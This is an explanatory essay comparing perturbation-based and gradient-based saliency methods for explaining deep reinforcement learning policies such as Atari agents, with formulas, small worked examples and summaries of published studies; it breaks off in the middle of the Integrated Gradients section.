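# Perturbation and gradient explanations of deep policies, and the theory behind each

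## Deep policies, importance scores and the criticism to be tested

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Its policy is the rule that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A deep policy is one computed by a neural network. Deep policies play video games and control robots, but their rules exist only as learned weights. Researchers who want to know why a policy picked an action therefore often ask only which parts of the observation mattered to the choice, and how much. Two families of methods give each part an importance score. Perturbation methods change the input and record how the output changes. Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to the input. Researchers disagree about what the scores mean and whether either family has a sound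 theory behind it.

### What goes in and what comes out

The usual example is an agent that plays games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the first deep Q-networks (DQNs) on these games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The console draws colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. A preprocessing step turns each frame grey, shrinks it, crops it to 84 by 84 and stacks the last four frames, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. One frame would not be enough, because it shows a ball's position but not its direction. More generally, earlier frames make the game more fully observable (*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its example network for the same stack, with about 1.7 million weights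 if the game has six actions.

A DQN has one output per valid action (between 4 and 18 in the games that Mnih and colleagues used). Each output estimates a Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking that action in the current state, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves to explore.

A Q-value is the sum of a state value and an advantage. The state value $V(s)$ is the reward to expect from state $s$ under the policy, and it is the same whichever action comes next. The advantage of an action $a$ is the remainder, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state value equals that Q-value, so the best action has an advantage of zero and the rest are zero or below. The difference between the best and second-best Q-values is called the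 action gap, and it can be tiny. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports an average gap of about 0.04 in the game Seaquest, in states whose average value was about 15, so the choice of action there depended on a difference of less than a third of one per cent of the network's output.

Other agents skip Q-values and output logits, which are raw action scores. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

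$$\mathrm{softmax}(z_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do logits of 102, 101 and 100. Only the differences between logits affect behaviour, so a method that scores a pixel by how far it moved the logits can give a high score to a pixel that didn't change behaviour. Many of these agents also have a separate output that estimates the state value.

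### What an importance score should show

An attribution is a set of importance scores, one for each input feature, for one output of the network. When the features are pixels, the scores can be drawn over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) write in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the map for a policy should pick out the key information in the current frame that the policy uses to select its action. This information may differ from the objects that matter in the game or the places a good human player would look. An explanation's fidelity is how well it matches what the policy actually depends on, and a map can look sensible without having any fidelity.

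Readers tend to infer more than this from the maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. In all 46, the papers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus of attention, and in 40 they also used those regions to explain its behaviour, for example that it aims at a gap in a wall. Only three claims had further experimental evidence.

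A perturbation method changes part of the frame, runs the network again and compares the new output with the original. The change might be covering a patch with a grey square, blurring it, or painting over a whole object with the background colour. If blurring the ball changes the action scores a great deal and blurring an empty corner changes nothing, the ball gets a high importance score and the corner a low one. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent, including one whose weights are secret. It requires one run of the network for every patch, and the user has to decide what to put in the patch's place.

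Gradient methods compute how fast the chosen output would rise or fall if each pixel became very slightly brighter, without changing the frame itself. A single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel, which requires access to the network's internals. The rate has an exact mathematical meaning, but it describes only tiny changes to the current frame. The plain method often produces a speckled map that is hard to read, and several variants exist mainly to clean it up.

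Perturbation and gradient methods are both still in use. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists both, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both to cross-check its results.

### Decision boundaries

A much smaller policy might play a game with a paddle and a ball. It receives two numbers, the sideways distance from paddle to ball and the ball's sideways speed, and has two actions, left and right. Each possible observation can therefore be plotted as a point on a plane. If we colour a point blue where the network scores "left" higher and red where it scores "right" higher, the line where the colours meet is the decision boundary. On that line the two scores tie, so the action gap is zero.

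If the scores are simple weighted sums of the two features, the line is straight, and the weights on distance and speed explain the whole policy. The two features then have the same relative importance everywhere along the line. The networks in common use are built from units that output zero for any negative input, so their line is made of many straight pieces and can double back on itself or enclose a red region inside the blue one. A feature that would change the action at one point on a folded line may have no effect a short distance away.

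When an environment has few states, a computer can map such regions completely. *STACHE* (2025) describes an exact search that finds the connected set of states around a given state where the action stays the same, and the smallest changes that flip the action. This is infeasible with pixel inputs, because even if each of the 28,224 inputs could only be black or white, there would be $2^{28{,}224}$ possible observations. The boundary between two actions is then a surface of 28,223 dimensions. Any drawing of it shows only a flat slice, and two slices through the same frame can look different.

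The distance between two observations is also a poor guide to how different they look. Let pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Switching one pixel from black to white moves the observation a distance of 1. Shifting all 28,224 inputs by one hundredth, which hardly anyone would notice, moves it 1.68. So a boundary can be close in a direction that produces no noticeable change, yet far away in every direction that corresponds to moving a ball or a paddle. Directions of the first kind seem to be common. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that directions of high sensitivity are "naturally abundant" in deep policies.

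### Why a policy is harder to explain than an image classifier

Most of these methods were first developed for image classifiers, and applying them to policies creates new problems. The worst one, as I read the numbers above, would be easy to miss in a heat map, so an invented example may help.

Suppose that in a Seaquest frame the best action has a Q-value of 15.00 and the runner-up has 14.96. Blurring a patch at the edge of the screen lowers every Q-value by 0.15, so the agent still chooses the same action. Blurring a patch around an approaching enemy lowers only the best action's Q-value, by 0.05, and the agent switches to the runner-up. A method that scores patches by the drop in the originally chosen action's Q-value gives the edge of the screen three times the score of the enemy.

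The high score correctly reflects how much the edge of the screen affects the agent's estimate of how good its situation is. It misleads only someone who wanted to know why the agent chose its action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that people who apply saliency maps to such agents often ignore this ambiguity. A classifier's output for "dog" does not also include an estimate of how good the situation is.

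Delayed rewards also make policies harder to explain. A classifier maps one image to one label, whereas an agent's action may earn its reward thousands of steps later, as Mnih and colleagues note. The reason for a move may then be an event that the current frame doesn't show, and a heat map can only highlight what is in the frame. Often the reason for choosing one action over another is also slight. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that a well-trained classifier gives the wrong labels probabilities near zero, while an agent may rate the actions it rejects only slightly below the one it takes.

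Explanations of policies are also harder to check than explanations of image classifiers. With a photograph of a dog, one can at least check whether the heat map falls on the dog. Even that weak test is unavailable for a policy, because no label marks the part of the frame that should have decided the move. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that without independent knowledge of a network's inner workings, an attribution can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell", and that this problem is worse for reinforcement learning agents.

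### The criticism, in three claims

The criticism is that perturbation scores have no firm theoretical basis and become unstable where a policy's decision boundaries are complex and high-dimensional. This combines three claims that need different evidence, and one can be true without the others. A derivative has an exact definition but can still change abruptly from one frame to the next, and a method that returned the same map for every frame would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation.

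*The score has no agreed definition.* A perturbation method must choose what replaces the original pixels, which output to measure, and how to turn the change into one number, and published methods choose differently. Some of this variety is harmless because the methods can answer different questions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) imagine an agent at a junction where left and right lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left only if it observes a road sign. The sign determines the action but contributes nothing to performance, so two methods that disagree about its importance may both be right. The criticism is serious if only taste decides between scores that answer the same question. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), by the same researchers, favours scores derived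 from explicit axioms. It lists both the gradient maps of Wang and colleagues and the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues as lacking the guarantees that axioms provide, so on its account the criticism applies to both families.

*The score is unstable.* A score is unstable if it changes a lot after a small change in the input, or after a change in some arbitrary setting of the method. The literature clearly supports the criticism about settings. Huber and colleagues call dependence on a choice of parameters one of the biggest drawbacks of perturbation methods, and *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that applying different perturbation sizes to the same state can give importance scores that can't be meaningfully compared. The criticism about decision boundaries has weaker support. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024)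 describes deep policies as highly non-convex and sensitive to imperceptible changes, but this concerns the policies' behaviour, not importance scores. It doesn't by itself show that perturbation scores are unstable, because a blur is a fairly large step and may skip over small folds that would affect a derivative. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) makes the same complaint about gradient methods, which it says often produce "noisy or unstable explanations".

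*The changed inputs are not valid tests of the network.* Painting out the ball in the latest of four stacked frames makes it vanish in mid-flight, which never happens in the game. The resulting input is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the policy met in training. Atrey and colleagues object that such changes are not "naturalistic" and that the learned function may not be well-defined on the resulting images. The network does return an output for any array of 28,224 numbers, but there is no reason to expect a sensible output for these images, because training never rewarded or punished it. Zuo and colleagues raise a similar worry about perturbation methods in particular, while Atrey and colleagues direct theirs at saliency maps generally. Greydanus and colleagues apply the objection to gradient methods instead. They write that a step along the gradient tends to move away from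 realistic images, whereas a local blur at least corresponds to something a person can describe, which is uncertainty about where the ball is.

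## How perturbation methods compute a score

A perturbation score is defined exactly by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to observe, and how to turn the changes in that output into one score per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 published methods in terms of these choices. The choices are independent of each other, and the paper recombines them to create more than 60 new methods. Perturbation scores have no single agreed definition because methods differ in these choices.

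### Removing, watching and summarising

A network that expects 28,224 numbers won't run on 28,223, so removing a pixel means giving it some other value. Let $f$ be the network's output, $x$ the observation, $D$ the set of all its features and $S$ the features that the method keeps. The simplest rule fills in the rest from a baseline $r$, such as an all-black or all-grey frame:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

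Here $x_S$ holds the original values of the kept features and $r_{\bar S}$ holds baseline values for the others. Other rules draw the replacements from real data or use a second network to generate plausible pixels, and researchers disagree about which rule is best justified.

For a classifier, the quantity to track is usually the probability of one class. For a policy, it could be the chosen action's Q-value, its advantage, the logits, the action probabilities or the state value. Covert and colleagues write $u(S)$ for this quantity when only the features in $S$ keep their values.

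Then the method must summarise. The most direct way is to remove one feature at a time and record the drop:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

A perturbation method can also start from an empty frame and add a single feature, or average over many combinations of kept and removed features. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ combinations, so methods that average have to sample combinations. Removing features one at a time takes only one run per feature, plus one for the original input.

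### Two features, two rankings

Even a tiny policy can show how much depends on the replacement value. Suppose an agent must decide whether to enter a dangerous room (action A) or walk past it (action B). It carries $x_1$ shields and sees $x_2$ coins in the room. One shield gives full protection, so a second adds nothing, while every coin makes the room more attractive. Its preference for A, meaning A's score minus B's score, is

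$$g = 3\min(x_1, 1) + x_2 - 2$$

With two shields and two coins, $g = 3 + 2 - 2 = 3$, and the agent goes in. Now replace one feature at a time and record how far $g$ falls:

| Replacement value | Drop in $g$ for shields | Drop in $g$ for coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Shields matter more than coins if the replacement is 0, and less if it is 1. Neither ranking is a mistake, since losing all its shields would bring the agent to its decision boundary, where $g = 0$, but losing one would make no difference. The policy has two inputs, no randomness and a decision boundary made of two straight pieces, so high dimensions or a complicated boundary can't explain the disagreement.

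A person asking about shields or coins can at least say which of the two comparisons they mean, but this is harder with pixels. A pixel value of 0 is black, which looks like empty background in most Atari games, whereas in a game with a pale background a black square looks like a new object.

### Covering a patch

Occlusion is the oldest of these methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position to test whether it relied on the object itself or on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

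For a policy that has chosen action $a$ in state $s$, the score of a patch is

$$\text{score}(\text{patch}) = Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)$$

where $s'$ is the same state with the patch covered. The three choices are a constant colour, the chosen action's Q-value, and one removal at a time. Huber and colleagues note that Zeiler and Fergus didn't spell out the algorithm, so they followed a software package that computes $1 - Q(s',a)$ instead. The two versions give the same map after rescaling, since $Q(s,a)$ is the same for every patch.

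Covering part of an image with a plain square removes the content underneath but also adds four edges and a block of colour. Greydanus and colleagues describe a grey square that increases a classifier's confidence that an image shows an elephant. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a similar case, in which a network classifies an oval piece of a picture on a blank canvas as a balloon. In such cases the score reflects both the loss of the old content and the effect of the new.

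### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the square with a soft local blur to avoid adding such content. Their method first makes a blurred copy $B$ of the current frame $I$, using a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels. It then mixes the copy into the original around the pixel at position $(i,j)$:

$$I' = (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I + M_{ij} \odot B$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a bell-shaped spot centred on $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). If the mask peaks at 1, the blurred copy supplies 61 per cent of a pixel's value at 5 pixels from the centre and 14 per cent at 10 pixels, so the blur has no hard edge.

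The agents in that work have a memory, and the blur changes only the latest frame, while everything the agent saw earlier stays as it was. Let $\pi_u$ be the logits for the original sequence of frames and $\pi_u'$ the logits after the blur. The policy score is half the squared distance between them:

$$\text{score}_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u - \pi_u' \rVert^2$$

A second map uses the state value instead, with the score $\tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps were sharper. To save time, they computed a score only at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result. An 80 by 80 frame then takes 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400.

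They preferred blurring to a gradient map because steps along the gradient tend to leave the set of realistic images. They interpreted the change caused by the blur as an approximate derivative in one meaningful direction, towards less certainty about where something is. This argument favours changes that a person can describe, but it doesn't establish that the blurred frames are realistic, and the console never draws a frame with one smudged region.

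The blur also removes different amounts of information from different objects. A Gaussian blur of width 3 leaves a single bright pixel on a black background with less than 2 per cent of its brightness, so blurring a very small ball comes close to deleting it. A wide, even area such as a wall hardly changes except at its edges. Covert and colleagues note that blurring a photograph fails to remove something as large as a mountain. They conclude that blurring doesn't fully remove features, because the output still depends on the pixels that were supposed to be gone. A low score in the middle of a large object is therefore weak evidence that the policy ignores the object.

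Squaring also removes the sign of each change, so the score doesn't show whether the blur made the chosen action more or less likely. Because the score adds up the changes for all actions, a region can still appear bright on the map when blurring it only affected two actions the agent was unlikely to take.

### Masking a whole object

A person usually wants to know about ghosts and pellets, and a map of patches gives no score to either as such. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore remove one object at a time. Their program finds objects by template matching, which slides a small reference picture of each object over the frame and looks for close matches. It paints over a matched object with the background colour to make a new state $s_o$, and computes

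$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

This is the occlusion formula with an object in place of a square, but Iyer and colleagues keep the sign of $w$. A positive $w$ marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative $w$ marks a "bad" one. They say the method takes two runs of the network per object, which is little computation when a frame has only a few objects.

The labels are easy to misread because a "good" object raises the Q-value of the chosen action but may raise the Q-values of all the other actions just as much, in which case it didn't affect the choice. The method also depends on someone supplying the right templates. If the policy relies on the score display or a flickering pixel at the edge, and no template covers it, the map can't show it.

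### Averaging over random masks

Occlusion, blurring and object masking all change one place while the rest of the frame stays intact. If a policy can read the same information from two places, removing either one alone may have no effect. Petsiuk and colleagues instead hide many parts at once, at random, and run the network on each masked image. Their method, RISE, defines the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible:

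$$\text{score}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

Nobody can run every possible mask, so the method estimates the average from $N$ random ones:

$$\text{score}(\lambda) \approx \frac{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)\, f(I \odot M_i)}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}$$

The map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by the network's output on the image with that mask applied. The factor $\mathbb{E}[M]$ corrects for how often the masks leave a pixel visible.

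If every pixel were switched on or off separately, there would be an astronomical number of possible masks, and fine speckle could change the output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The enlarged masks include values between 0 and 1, which dim pixels without blacking them out.

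In the shields and coins example, with replacement by 0 and each feature kept half the time, $g$ averages 2 when the shields stay (the mean of 3 and 1) and 1.5 when the coins stay (the mean of 3 and 0). The order is the same as before, but these scores are not drops in $g$. Both include the overall average of $g$, 0.5, which is not attributable to either feature.

That shared amount can cause trouble with Q-values. Suppose a network returned 15 for every masked frame. No pixel would matter, so all pixels should get the same score. But with 1,000 masks of zeros and ones, where each pixel has a 50% chance of being visible, some pixels are visible more often than others, and the scores scatter around 15 with a standard deviation of about 0.47. That is more than ten times the average action gap of 0.04 in Seaquest. Smoother masks would reduce the scatter, and dividing by the number of times each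 pixel was actually visible would remove it in this case. Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE for class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and cause much less of this noise.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME also hides random combinations of parts, but it summarises the results with a small linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Each altered image corresponds to a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every superpixel left alone and a 0 for every one turned grey. The program runs the network on the altered image $z$ and then looks for a model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that predicts the network's outputs from the list. (This $g$ is LIME's own notation and has nothing to do with the preference in the example.) The fit minimises

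$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original image $x$ and the altered one. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes images close to the original count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the influence of distant ones fades. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of superpixels and fits only their weights. Those weights are the scores.

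LIME has many settings: how to cut the image into superpixels, what colour to replace them with, how wide to make $\sigma$, how many samples to draw and how many superpixels to keep. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can't be faithful if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input. But the user can measure how well the model fits the sampled outputs and report the error, which plain occlusion doesn't allow. They also acknowledge that superpixels can't explain some behaviour. For example, a list of present and absent patches can't show why a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

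However, a good fit doesn't show which replacement to use. If LIME fits a constant as well as the two weights in the example of the shields and coins, it finds weights of 3 and 2 with replacement by 0, and weights of 0 and 1 with replacement by 1. Both linear models reproduce $g$ exactly on all four combinations, so both have zero error, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

All this sampling takes time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Hardware has improved since, but a game produces many frames per second, and a video of saliency maps requires repeating the sampling for each frame. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* mainly uses a method that passes relevance backwards through the network, partly because perturbation needs so many forward runs.

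### Scoring the choice of action

SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) changes the output and the summary but does not specify a removal rule. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Explain Your Move* because they thought earlier maps highlighted too much. They illustrate the problem with a chess position in which White moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but losing it would hurt White whatever the next move. Removing it therefore lowers the Q-value of every move, and both object masking and the blur method's scores mark it as important. Removing one of the black pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the one played, so a score that adds up changes over all moves highlights that pawn too.

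SARFA has one term for each problem. The first starts by converting the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and measures how much probability the chosen action $\hat a$ loses when the feature is removed:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If the removal lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity.

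For the second term, which they call relevance, they leave out the chosen action and apply the softmax to the rest, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the rejected actions. They compare this distribution before and after the removal using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

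So $K$ is 1 if the rejected actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 the more the removal reshuffles them. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is small whenever either of them is small:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Huber and colleagues give a different formula in the appendix to their benchmark, where $K$ is the KL divergence itself, so $K$ increases with the divergence instead of decreasing. A feature that affected only the chosen action would then have a divergence of zero and hence a score of zero, though SARFA should reward exactly this kind of feature.

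The invented Seaquest frame from earlier, in which only blurring the enemy changed the agent's move, shows what SARFA gains. With just the best action and the runner-up, the formulas give:

| Score | Edge of the screen | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the chosen action's Q-value | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Half the squared change, over both actions | 0.0225 | 0.00125 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.025 |

Squaring widens the edge's lead from three times the enemy's score to eighteen times, and only SARFA ranks the enemy first. (With a single rejected action $K$ is always 1, so the whole effect comes from $\Delta p$.)

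The relevance term $K$ penalizes less than its description suggests, at least when there are few actions. Suppose the Q-values are 2, 1 and 0, and removing a feature raises the runner-up from 1 to 2. The chosen action loses 0.197 of its probability only because the runner-up's Q-value rose, which is the effect $K$ should suppress. But $D_{KL}$ is only 0.067, so $K$ is 0.94, and the penalty lowers the score only from 0.329 to 0.325. Even if the runner-up took all the probability among the rejected actions, $K$ would only fall to 0.76. $K$ can fall further in a chess position with dozens of legal moves, and Puri and colleagues found that the combined score matched the pieces chosen by expert players better than either term did alone.

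Another weakness of SARFA is that its scores depend on the scale of the rewards when it applies a softmax to Q-values. Multiplying every reward for the Seaquest agent by 100 would multiply its Q-values by 100 and leave its behavior unchanged, but the enemy's SARFA score would rise from 0.025 to 0.83. With three or more actions, rescaling can also change which of two features ranks higher. Agents that output logits don't have this problem, because the softmax is part of their policy and the scale of the logits affects the action probabilities.

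*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a failure of SARFA in a simplified Pac-Man game. When little food was left, SARFA began to link nearby features to directions other than the one the agent took. The paper suggests that this happens because $K$ comes to dominate the score, but why the amount of food matters remained unknown. Puri and colleagues list other limits of their method. Because it removes features, it can't show that an empty square was important, though empty squares often matter in chess. Removal can also produce impossible states, such as a board without a king, which they had to forbid. And SARFA tests one feature at a time, so it can miss features that work together.

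### Whether the maps help people

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh. In one task, participants watched a short clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In another task, they predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Results varied by scene. In one scene, three quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets.

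In the better-known study, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods, and the player had to find the winning move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
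| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA maps helped players, but the other two kinds left them worse off than no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the Greydanus maps often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. With the Iyer maps, accuracy fell by more than half and players took longer, according to the paper's own figures, although its text describes these maps as marginally better than no map.

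These numbers measure how much a map helps a person solve a puzzle, not its fidelity to the program's reasoning. A map that pointed to the right pieces would help the player even if the program had chosen its move for other reasons. A map that faithfully showed what drives the program's estimate of the whole position would highlight the idle queen and distract the player. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a map looks. They raise a related objection to the comparison with expert players, which tests agreement with human reasoning rather than with the agent's.

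The chess result has two further limitations. First, Puri and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the Iyer method, adapting a score designed for objects in video games to single chess pieces. Second, the moves came from Stockfish 10, which evaluates positions with hand-made rules and searches ahead through possible continuations. A gradient method couldn't have explained those moves, since Stockfish isn't fully differentiable, but this evidence that SARFA is useful to people also doesn't come from a deep policy.

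## How gradient methods compute a score, and what their axioms guarantee

Gradient methods need a differentiable function, so they work on a deep policy, which is already trained using derivatives, but not on Stockfish. During training, a backward pass through the network computes how each weight affects the error. A gradient explanation uses the same kind of pass to compute how each pixel affects an output.

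### The plain gradient

If $f$ is the output to explain, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, the plain gradient gives feature $i$ the score

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged, $f$ is made of linear pieces. Within each piece, $f$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the gradient is the list of those weights. The plain gradient therefore gives the exact effect of any input change that stays within the current piece, but no information about the function beyond it.

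Wang and colleagues brought the method to deep reinforcement learning, where Atrey and colleagues call it Jacobian saliency, after the matrix of all the partial derivatives. The network that Wang and colleagues explained has two streams, one that estimates the state value and one that estimates the advantages, so they could draw a map for each:

$$\left|\nabla_s \hat V(s)\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\nabla_s \hat A(s,a^*)\right|, \quad a^* = \arg\max_a \hat A(s,a)$$

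In the driving game Enduro, the value map lit up at the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map was nearly empty when the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was directly in front. Having separate maps partly solves the Seaquest problem, in which a pixel scores highly because it affects the value of the situation and not the choice of action.

The separation isn't quite clean, however. The network combines its streams as

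$$Q(s,a) = \hat V(s) + \Bigl(\hat A(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \hat A(s,a')\Bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. If brightening a pixel raised every $\hat A$ by the same amount, the average would rise by that amount too and no Q-value would change. A map of the raw $\hat A(s,a^*)$ would still mark the pixel. A safer choice is to differentiate the gap between two actions, $Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,b)$, because anything they share cancels. This works for logits as well.

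Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign, but the sign is hard to interpret. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. The sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, not whether the ball raises it. They also recommend capping the scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest and can otherwise make the map almost black.

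### Where the slope is zero

The agent with shields and coins from the previous section has the preference $g = 3\min(x_1,1) + x_2 - 2$ for entering the room. With two shields and two coins, its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The zero is correct because a small change in the number of shields doesn't affect $g$. But with two coins and no shields, the agent would be at its decision boundary, and the gradient doesn't show this.

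Researchers use the term saturation for cases where a feature has a large effect overall but none locally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the one-unit network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $\min(x,1)$. The shields term in $g$ is three times this function. At exactly one shield, the term's slope is 3 below and 0 above, so the gradient doesn't exist. Software libraries usually set the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, so the gradient they compute would give the agent's only shield no importance.

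A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, gradient times input is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total. In the example it gives $(0, 2)$, because two shields times a slope of zero is zero. It also gives zero to every pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is encoded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output's score backwards layer by layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one of LRP's standard rules gives the same scores as gradient times input if all the network's nonlinearities are ReLUs.

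SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to clean up speckled gradient maps. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye, because no ground truth exists, and in 200 random photographs found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient.

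SmoothGrad does little to correct saturation. In the example, the score for shields is 3 times the probability that the noise removes more than one shield. If shields range from 0 to 2, the largest recommended noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 shields, which gives a score of about 0.02. A standard deviation of one shield would raise the score to 0.48. The noise level therefore determines how far from the input the method can detect an effect, much as the replacement value determined the ranking for perturbation methods.

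### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients reaches beyond the flat stretch by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline $x'$, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the actual input, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along it. If the baseline is black, moving along the line fades the frame in from a black screen.

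From a baseline of no shields and no coins, the line runs through the points $(2t, 2t)$. The slope for shields is 3 until $t = \tfrac12$, when the agent has one shield, and 0 afterwards. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. The slope for coins is 1 throughout, which gives a score of 2. From a baseline of one shield and one coin, the slope for shields is 0 along the whole line.

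| Baseline | Shields | Coins | Sum of scores | Change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 − (−2) = 5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

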